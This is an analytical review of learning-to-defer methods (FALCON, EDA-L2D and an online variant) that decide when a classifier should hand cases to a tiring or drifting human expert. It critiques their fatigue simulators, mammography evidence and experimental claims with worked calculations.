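Here m is the number of cases at which accuracy falls fastest. A Cifar100 session has 200 images. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the expert's accuracy starts at 80% and reaches 90% at about the 13th case. It is still 84% at the 50th case, but drops to 51% by the 100th and 45% by the 150th.

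When simulated experts make an error, they pick one of the wrong categories at random, so they are as likely to mistake normal tissue for cancer as cancer for normal tissue. Real mammogram readers seem to change mainly in their criterion, which is how suspicious a case must look before they flag it, and the simulator doesn't model this.

### Choosing within a budget

FALCON treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each can earn a reward, use up part of a budget and change the situation for later choices. For each case, the system receives the image and the current value of ρ, and chooses either the AI or the human. If it chooses the human, ρ goes up by one, and the simulator decides at random whether the answer is right, with the new accuracy as the probability. If it chooses the AI, ρ stays the same. A correct answer from either earns a reward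 of 1.

The system learns by trial and error, using a standard method, proximal policy optimisation. After a batch of simulated sessions, training raises the probability of choices that led to more correct answers than expected. It also limits how much these probabilities change in each update. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the training objective gives no added benefit for raising a 50% chance of deferring a case above 60% in a single update.

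Two numbers called Lagrange multipliers keep coverage within bounds. One makes deferral more costly when the system uses the human too much, and the other encourages deferral when it uses the human too little. After each round of training, they change as follows:

λ_upper ← max(0, λ_upper + α × (human use − upper limit))

λ_lower ← max(0, λ_lower + α × (lower limit − human use))

The constant α is 0.035. Suppose the limits are 40% and 50% of cases, and the system currently sends the human 60%. The upper multiplier then grows by 0.0035 per round, and keeps growing until the added penalty on deferral brings the human's share down to 50%. If the share falls below 50%, the multiplier shrinks. A designer can produce versions of the system for different coverage levels by training with different limits.

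FALCON also has a form of memory, a type of neural network layer called S5 that can carry information across hundreds of steps. But in the published procedure, the system receives only the image and the count, with no information about whether the expert's earlier answers were right. It therefore cannot directly distinguish an expert who tires after 50 cases from one who tires after 100. Mou and colleagues' system, EDA-L2D, does use the expert's recent record.

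### Results with simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues call their set of tests FA-L2D. They compared FALCON with four earlier methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, and measured accuracy at coverage levels from 0% to 100%. The main score is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which equals the system's average accuracy across all coverage levels. Each figure below is the mean of three training runs, which typically differed by about 0.1 points.

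| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | 74.01 | 71.01 | 3.00 |
| Chaoyang | 84.13 | 83.24 | 0.89 |
| Flickr10K (emotions that photographs evoke) | 64.40 | 63.26 | 1.14 |
| MiceBone (microscope images of mouse bone) | 86.08 | 84.61 | 1.47 |

They also ran three tests on Cifar100, each with a different kind of expert. One expert stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, one improved at first and then declined gradually, and one fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. For each test, they trained the systems either on that expert's accuracy curve or on the usual mixture.

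| Simulated expert | FALCON, trained on this curve | Gain over best earlier method | FALCON, trained on the mixture | Gain over best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 79.58 | 0.80 | 79.70 | 2.45 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.93 | 3.83 | 76.20 | 4.64 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 5.00 | 71.68 | 4.19 |

With the steady expert, Zhang and colleagues found that dividing the work between human and AI brought no improvement. With the two tiring experts, both FALCON and the earlier methods did better at intermediate coverage than the AI or the human did alone, which Zhang and colleagues see as evidence for adaptive cooperation. In their simulator, though, even a random division of the work would usually do better than either alone. The mid-range Cifar100 expert averages 62% over all 200 images and 77% over the first 100 they handle, while the AI is right on 65%. Giving each of them a random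 half of the images would produce 71% accuracy, higher than either achieves alone.

### What fatigue can change when the number of deferrals is fixed

The following derivation is not Zhang and colleagues' own, but it follows from the rules of their simulator. The expert's chance of being right on their first case is w(1), on their second w(2), and so on, whatever the images show and however many cases the AI answers in between. If the system defers n cases, the expected number of correct human answers is always:

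w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)

The system cannot raise this total by changing which cases it sends the expert or when it sends them. It can only affect how many of the remaining cases the AI gets right, so for any fixed n, the best policy is to defer the n cases on which the AI is least likely to be right. Fatigue does not affect this choice.

Fatigue affects the best value of n. Suppose a session has four cases, and the AI has a 95%, 85%, 60% and 50% chance of being right on them. The expert is right 90% of the time on the first case they handle, then 80%, 60% and 50% on the next three. In the table, the system always defers the cases that are hardest for the AI.

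| Cases deferred | Correct human answers | Correct AI answers | Total | Total if the expert stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 | 3.60 |

The best number of deferrals is two if the expert tires and three if not. Finding that number requires planning. If the AI's accuracies on the cases were 85%, 50%, 95% and 60%, in order of arrival, a system that compared only current accuracies would defer the first case, where the fresh expert is slightly better than the AI, and then the second. By the last case, the expert's accuracy would be down to 60%, no better than the AI's, and the expected total would be 3.25 instead of 3.50.

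A planned session avoids this by using the same threshold throughout. It defers a case only if the AI's chance of being right is below the expert's accuracy on the last planned deferral, which is 80% in this example. That the expert is fresh at the start is not a reason to send them easier cases. A system that used its whole allowance on the first n cases would do no better than one that chose n cases at random.

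FALCON's training departs slightly from this ideal because it discounts later rewards by 1% per step. A correct answer 100 cases from now counts 37% as much as one now, so the timing of deferrals affects the training reward even though it does not affect accuracy.

### Where the gains could come from

Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON did better than the other methods at every coverage level. But at equal coverage all methods defer the same number of cases, so in this simulator the human should be equally accurate under each method. FALCON's advantage must therefore come mainly from the cases the AI handles.

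The main score makes it possible to estimate how large a difference this requires. Let a be the AI's accuracy on all cases. Let A be the chance that the system would defer a randomly chosen case the AI gets wrong before a randomly chosen case it gets right. If a method defers the same number of cases in every session at a given coverage level, its score is:

score = human part + a²/2 + a(1 − a) × A

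The human part is the same for all methods. On Cifar100, a is 0.65, so FALCON's 3-point lead over L2D-Pop, the best earlier method, corresponds to a difference in A of 0.13. With the mid-range expert, A would be about 76% for FALCON and 63% for L2D-Pop. FALCON's whole lead could therefore come from being better at recognising which photographs the AI gets wrong, which would help just as much with an expert who never tired.

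Random deferral, with an A of 50%, would score about 68 with the same expert. Not all the earlier methods were strong competitors on Cifar100, where one of them, EA-L2D, scored only 66.26. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to EA-L2D estimating an expert's accuracy from counts of answers in each category, which works badly with 100 categories. They did not test the obvious comparison, a rule that defers the cases on which the AI is least confident.

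Another possible explanation is that the classifiers differ. Some deferral methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which can make the classifier less accurate. Comparing the methods at 100% coverage, where the classifier handles every case, would test this, because any difference must then come from the classifier.

Differences between sessions in the number of deferrals probably explain very little. If a method deferred half of the images on average but a few more in some sessions than in others, the extra cases would go to a more tired expert. With 200 shuffled images, the number of deferrals would typically vary by about seven. Even where the mid-range expert's accuracy falls fastest, this would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points.

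The gains were larger with tiring experts than with the steady one, so fatigue probably plays some part, possibly by making the earlier methods harder to train. Zhang and colleagues trained them on simulated experts who answered every image in the session, including the many they would answer badly after 100 cases. The expert in these records is more tired than the one the system will use if it defers only half of the images. The records also contain many random errors, which don't help the system learn which images to defer.

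Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the source of the gain by adding S5 memory to Mozannar and Sontag's method. This raised accuracy at high coverage but lowered it at low coverage, and FALCON did better throughout. They conclude that the gain comes from combining memory with a model of fatigue. But the modified method kept its original training objective, while FALCON learns by trial and error, so the two differ in training as well as in the fatigue model. A better test would be to train FALCON with the count of the expert's cases hidden. If it still did as well at equal coverage, the count could not explain its lead.

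### A curve from mammography

Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a curve that they describe as real radiologists' performance, in which "recall" falls from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. A simulated expert followed this curve while classifying the Chaoyang tissue images, and no radiologist used the system. FALCON again did better than the other methods.

The curve comes from Cowley and Gale (1997), *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*. They analysed results from PERFORMS, a British scheme in which mammogram readers test themselves on difficult cases. They found no significant effect of time of day, but performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes.

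"Recall" here may mean sensitivity, as it does in machine learning, rather than calling women back. Scott and Gale, in *How much is enough?*, describe the PERFORMS scheme's Correct Recall score as a measure of sensitivity. The 78% and 66% are therefore probably shares of the women who needed recalling, and do not measure how often readers correctly cleared the others.

FALCON's test treats these figures as accuracy on all cases, which could exaggerate the decline considerably. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, about a third of the 120 cases in Cowley and Gale's study were malignant, and readers tended to miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms over time. If sensitivity fell by 12 points and specificity rose by 6, accuracy on such a set would not change. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues interpret the result as a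 rising threshold, although a misprint in their summary describes specificity as both rising and falling.

Cowley and Gale's abstract also gives the start of the decline in minutes, while FALCON needs it in cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report in their trial protocol that English screening readers read about two women's cases a minute. At that speed, a reader would finish 100 cases in 50 minutes, before the decline began. People probably work more slowly on a difficult test. If so, the number of cases after which they tire on a test would not apply to ordinary screening.

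Later data from real screening give little support to the curve. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant fall in cancer detection over the course of 200 women. An earlier paper, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at one English centre. The recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. FALCON's experts are still warming up or near their best during those twenty cases, and decline most steeply much later.

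Readers who usually work for longer do not seem to do worse either. Scott and Gale compared the PERFORMS scores of 451 readers with their usual working habits. Those who usually read for less than 30 minutes at a time had a lower d′ than the rest, but there were only nine of them, and the other groups did not differ. This is weak evidence about fatigue, because the readers may not have taken the test the way they usually work.

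Even taken at face value, a 12-point fall is much smaller than most of the falls in the simulator. The Chaoyang experts lose between 20 and 40 points from peak to minimum, and the Cifar100 experts lose between 30 and 60. Among the laboratory sessions that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, only the chest CT experiment showed a fall of that size. The steady expert may be a better model of routine breast screening, and dividing the work with that expert brought no improvement.

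### Rest and difficult cases

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people tire in different ways and that FALCON wrongly treats every case as equally tiring. Its simulated experts are also equally accurate on every image after a given number of cases, so they do as well on a blurred photograph as on a clear one. This favours deferral, because real people often find the AI's difficult cases difficult too. Chaoyang and MiceBone include labels from real people, but FA-L2D uses them only to establish the correct answers.

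If difficult cases were more tiring, the choice of cases would affect the expert's later accuracy even with n fixed. Sending the expert the cases that are hardest for the AI might no longer be the best policy, since a few very hard ones early on could make the expert less accurate on many later ones. FALCON's designers plan to let the amount of fatigue depend on the case.

The expert's count also never falls during a session. If the AI answers 50 cases in a row, the simulated expert returns as tired as before, whereas Savla and Frazzoli's drone operators recover whenever they are idle. Suppose an expert starts at 92% accuracy, loses 0.2 points with each case they handle and regains 0.2 points, up to the original 92%, with each case the AI handles. If they handle 50 out of 100 cases, they can expect to get 43.6 right by taking the first 50 in a row, or 46 by taking every second case. FALCON's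 simulator would give both schedules the same score.

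## A deferral system that learns from the expert's recent record

EDA-L2D, which Mou and colleagues published in 2026, learns from training records how an expert's accuracy changes, and it can also use the expert's latest results. FALCON, by contrast, learns to plan around fatigue curves that its designers wrote, and it receives no feedback on whether the expert's last answer was right.

EDA-L2D assumes that an expert's accuracy changes with time rather than workload, so there is no benefit in saving the expert for later. It can send them many cases while they are most accurate and stop when their accuracy falls. Suppose an expert's accuracy varies between 80% and 95%. If the AI's confidence on an image is 99%, it should answer no matter when the image arrives. If its confidence is 88%, the right choice depends on how accurate the expert is at that time. A rule that tracks time helps only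 when the AI's confidence falls within the expert's range, as it does here.

Mou and colleagues study deferral to an expert whose accuracy changes. They distinguish this problem from the sequential deferral of Joshi and colleagues (2023), which concerns tasks that unfold in steps, such as a course of medical treatment.

### One loss, two designs

EDA-L2D adds up Mozannar and Sontag's training loss over all positions in a session:

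loss = Σₜ { −log pₜ(true label) − rₜ × log pₜ(defer) }

Here pₜ is the share of the total score that the network gives an option at position t, and rₜ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. If the expert has a chance a of being right and the AI's best label has a chance b, the loss is lowest when deferral gets a share of a ÷ (1 + a) and the label gets b ÷ (1 + a). When the expert's accuracy is 92% and the AI's is 85%, the shares are 47.9% and 44.3%, so the system defers. If the expert's accuracy has fallen to 78% when a similar image arrives, the shares are 43.8% and 47.8%, so the AI answers.

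The simpler of the two designs has a separate deferral output, or head, for each position in the session. A session of 50 images needs 50 heads, which share one classifier. This design receives no information about the expert's answers during the session and has no head for a 51st image.

The other design uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, it receives the image's features and a record of whether the expert's last observed answer was right. This record updates after every expert answer during training, but in use it updates only after the network defers a case.

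That difference could mislead the network. If the expert makes one mistake and the AI then answers the next ten cases, the network receives "wrong" ten times. In training, the same input would have meant that the expert made ten mistakes in a row, and nothing in the input marks a result as old.

### Three annotators whose accuracy changed

The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of labels collected from 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*). Each worker sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, in about 15 minutes. After every 20 photographs, workers labelled an obvious one as an attention check.

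Mou and colleagues chose three of these annotators. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy halfway through and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. They turned each record into a 50-step curve and trained the systems with a simulated expert whose accuracy followed it. The table gives accuracy on new images. The baseline is an ordinary deferral system that ignores time.

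| Annotator | Baseline | One head per step | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The largest gain came from annotator 454, who got only six of ten attention checks right. Peterson and colleagues excluded such people from their analysis, and an employer using the same checks might have stopped sending this person work.

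Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones. The recurrent version beat the baseline by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0) and by 1.8 points for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3). Its 0.8-point gain for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9) could be due to chance.

This test shows that the gains persist when some images are harder for the annotator than others, a difference the simulator does not model. It is much weaker evidence that the system could anticipate a decline, because the researchers built each curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed. The system had in effect already learned when this person would fail in this session. Even the curve for a steady annotator with 95% accuracy would vary by chance by about 5 percentage points, since each value on it is based on about 20 answers, and a system trained on that curve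 could benefit from this random variation. A fair test would estimate the curve from some of a person's sessions and apply it to others.

The annotators labelled every image themselves, so the records also cannot show whether the change depended on time passing or on the number of images labelled. If annotator 454 lost interest after labelling 120 images, they would never reach that point in a system that sent them only half of the 200. EDA-L2D would still withdraw work three-fifths of the way through the session, when they had labelled only about 60.

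### How many declines chance would produce

Mou and colleagues compared each annotator's accuracy in the first and second halves of their session and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten points. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, and the researchers cite these nine as evidence that accuracy drifts even in a simple task.

Peterson and colleagues removed 14 people for failing the checks, which left 2,557. Nine of those who remained had declined, or about one in 284, compared with nine of the 14 who were removed. The checks therefore caught a large share of the worst cases.

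Some of the nine declines could be luck. If all 2,557 people had a steady accuracy of 94.9%, the average that Mou and colleagues report, the difference between two halves of 100 images each would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. By the binomial distribution, each person would have about a 0.046% chance of a fall of more than ten points, so chance alone would produce about one such fall.

But some annotators are less accurate than others, and their scores vary more. If a tenth of them were right on 88% of images and the rest on 95.7%, the average would be the same, but chance would produce about three such falls. If a fifth were right on 87% and the rest on 97%, chance would produce about seven. The count of nine is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the annotators' accuracy varied.

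A simple check would be to count the people who improved by more than ten points. Chance produces as many large rises as large falls, so a clear excess of falls would be evidence of real decline, although learning during the task could add to the rises.

Chance cannot explain every decline. Annotator 1004 got about 17 of 20 consecutive images wrong, which is practically impossible by chance for someone who is usually right 95% of the time. Mou and colleagues also found that other annotators labelled the same images accurately, so difficult images were not the cause. Those 20 images alone would lower the second half's accuracy by about 16 points, and the annotator then recovered, so this looks more like a lapse than a steady decline with time on task.

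*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar task, in which 30 online workers identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs, each shown for 2.5 seconds or less. The paper reports that performance stayed consistent throughout, but the sample was too small to rule out rare declines. If performance declines in one worker in 284, a group of 30 has only about a 10% chance of including such a worker.

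### Chest X-rays and tweets

For the second experiment, Mou and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The dataset has no record of any radiologist's accuracy over time, so they constructed one. They took the pattern of change over a working week from the Vosshenrich data on edits to residents' reports and fitted it to an accuracy range of 69.5% to 88.5%.

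That range came from three radiologists' results on different diseases. The lowest score was for recognising consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, and the highest was for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. The 19-point gap is therefore a difference between diseases, and nobody had observed a radiologist's accuracy change by that much during a week.

Even so, Mou and colleagues found that within this range "the drift is too small to change the deferral decision". So they doubled the differences between days and multiplied the changes within each day by six, or by three for a second curve from an emergency department. The simulated radiologist's accuracy on the first curve then ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

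With this expert, the recurrent version raised the average area under the curve for 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836, and from 0.774 to 0.806 on the emergency department curve. The version with one head per step did equally well on both. These results show the method can follow a very large change. Mou and colleagues call the curves a stress test rather than an estimate of real performance, and their reason for amplifying the drift suggests that the method would have brought little or no gain with the smaller, more realistic drift.

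Like FALCON's simulator, this one does not model changes in criterion, because the simulated radiologist is always as likely to miss a finding that is present as to report one that is absent.

In the third experiment, the task was to sort 24,783 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language and neither. Sessions had only ten tweets, and the simulated moderator's accuracy followed one of three curves. It fell in a straight line from 100% to 55%, rose and then fell in the warm-up and fatigue pattern that FALCON uses, or improved with practice.

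| Moderator's accuracy | Baseline | One head per step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

The AI alone was right about 88% of the time. Under the linear decline, a rule that ignored the tweets' content and switched to the AI after the third tweet would score about 90.1%. The baseline did better without using time, by choosing suitable tweets for the moderator. The third curve shows that EDA-L2D can also learn to defer more as a person improves, if the training records contain that pattern.

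### What feedback adds

Despite the name "expert-drift-adapted", most of the system's gain does not depend on monitoring the expert. In the first experiment, the recurrent version without feedback kept 89% to 98% of its advantage over the baseline. With the annotators' real answers, feedback changed accuracy by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 points.

A recurrent network can track its position in a session without any information about the expert. If the expert's accuracy always follows the same curve, position is enough to predict it. The version with one head per step has only this information, and it performed just as well. In these experiments, EDA-L2D therefore mainly learns how accuracy changes with position in the session, whereas the filters for crowd workers depend on evidence from the session itself.

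Feedback should matter more when the expert's accuracy departs from the timetable. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by up to 15 points for five consecutive images, without retraining the systems. The table shows each version's percentage-point gain over the baseline during the deepest dips.

| Annotator's curve | One head per step | Recurrent, with feedback | Recurrent, no feedback |
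|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 2.80 | 2.43 | 1.85 |
| 1004 | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 54 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Feedback helped the recurrent version in every case, and it helped more when the expert's accuracy dipped than when it didn't. But the version with one head per step, which gets no feedback, did at least as well. Five images are too few to reveal a change of this size. An expert who drops from 95% to 80% accuracy still has a 33% chance of getting all five right, and one who stays at 95% has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake.

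The recurrent version was also less reliable when sessions ran longer than in training. It scored 1.58 points below the baseline over ten extra images when an expert like annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than before. The other version, which reused its last head, stayed slightly above the baseline.

Delayed feedback helped less than incomplete or partly wrong feedback. For annotator 454, feedback normally added 0.36 points. It added 0.27 when the researchers reversed 30% of the results and 0.25 when they hid three-quarters of them, but only 0.15 when results arrived once every ten images. These differences are uncertain because the gains varied between training runs. In breast screening, some missed cancers are found only after months or years, so a system would receive those results long after the session had ended.

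### Recovery that goes unobserved

An unexpected decline in the expert's accuracy is easier to detect than an unexpected recovery. If the expert gets worse while the system is consulting them, their mistakes appear in the record, and the system can lower its estimate of their accuracy. If they recover while the AI is answering every case, their record doesn't change, so the estimate can stay too low indefinitely.

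A learned timetable helps if the expert recovers at a predictable time, such as after lunch every day, but not if the expert takes an unscheduled break. The recurrent version may even keep predicting low accuracy after such a break, because it keeps receiving the expert's last mistake as if it were new.

The worker in the tracking example is right 95% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired, and the AI is right 85% of the time. If the system estimates an 80% chance that the worker is tired, it sends all cases to the AI. If the worker has in fact recovered, the AI will get, on average, 10 fewer of the next 100 cases right than the worker would have.

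To find out whether the worker is still tired, the system could send some test cases. It would take six correct answers in a row to bring the chance of tiredness below 40%, the point at which the worker's expected accuracy matches the AI's. If the worker is still tired, sending those six cases would produce an average of 0.9 fewer correct answers than leaving them with the AI. Sending them together completes the test after six cases, while sending one case in ten takes 60, by which time more than half the benefit is gone. But testing only once, early on, would miss a later recovery.

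Mou and colleagues suggest occasional test deferrals as a remedy but do not include them in EDA-L2D. Seeded targets could serve the same purpose without risking a real case.

### Exploring among experts who change

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) build such tests into the system. Their method learns as it handles cases, working with several experts whose availability and accuracy may change. For each case, it either picks a label itself or consults one available expert. It then learns only whether that choice was right and what any consultation cost, not what the other experts would have said.

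The system usually takes the option with the highest score. With probability γₜ, it instead picks at random among all the labels and available experts:

γₜ = min(½, t^(−1/3))

Random choices become rarer as the system gains experience, as this calculation from the formula shows.

| Cases so far | Chance that the next choice is random | Expected random choices so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 30 |
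| 1,000 | 10% | 148 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 694 |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 3,229 |

These choices cause wrong diagnoses as well as a few unnecessary referrals, because the system also picks labels at random. With a yes-or-no diagnosis and one expert, two-thirds of the random choices are guesses, and half of those guesses are wrong. If the system's preferred choice is right 90% of the time, guessing would add about 40 errors in the first 1,000 cases. A hospital could not accept that many and could restrict random choices to referrals, but the published guarantee would not cover the altered method.

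The guarantee limits regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Dang and colleagues proved that expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving its upper limit takes eight times as many cases. The proof assumes, roughly, that a single, simple linear rule can make the best choice on every case.

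A fixed strategy can use anything in the input, including the time, so it can still respond when an expert's accuracy declines predictably with time. If nothing in the input reveals the decline, the best fixed strategy treats the expert as having one average accuracy. In the opening example, where an expert fell from 92% to 78% over 100 cases, a strategy would score 85% without the time in its input and 86.75% with it. Without the time, the guarantee is therefore only that the system's accuracy will approach 85%.

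Dang and colleagues also prove a stronger limit, in which regret grows with √T, if nearly all of the probability-based score falls on one option for every case. Each expert's score is one minus their expected cost, and the labels' scores always add up to one, so an expert can never hold more than half of the total. The stronger limit therefore applies only when one label is almost certain and the experts are almost worthless, which leaves almost no reason to defer. For 10,000 cases, the experts' scores could add up to no more than about 0.01.

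In the main test by Dang and colleagues, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with help from three simulated experts. Each expert at first classified two categories perfectly and guessed on the others, and these strengths shifted during the test. Dang and colleagues report that the system mostly consulted experts on articles those experts could classify, and that its accuracy rose as the experts changed.

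This test used a different learning method from the one the proof covers, and it explored more. Half of the choices were random for the first 400 articles, and about 6,100 were random in total, which is acceptable over 100,000 news articles. On the same schedule, a system learning about one radiologist from scratch in a single session of 100 scans would make half of its choices at random throughout.
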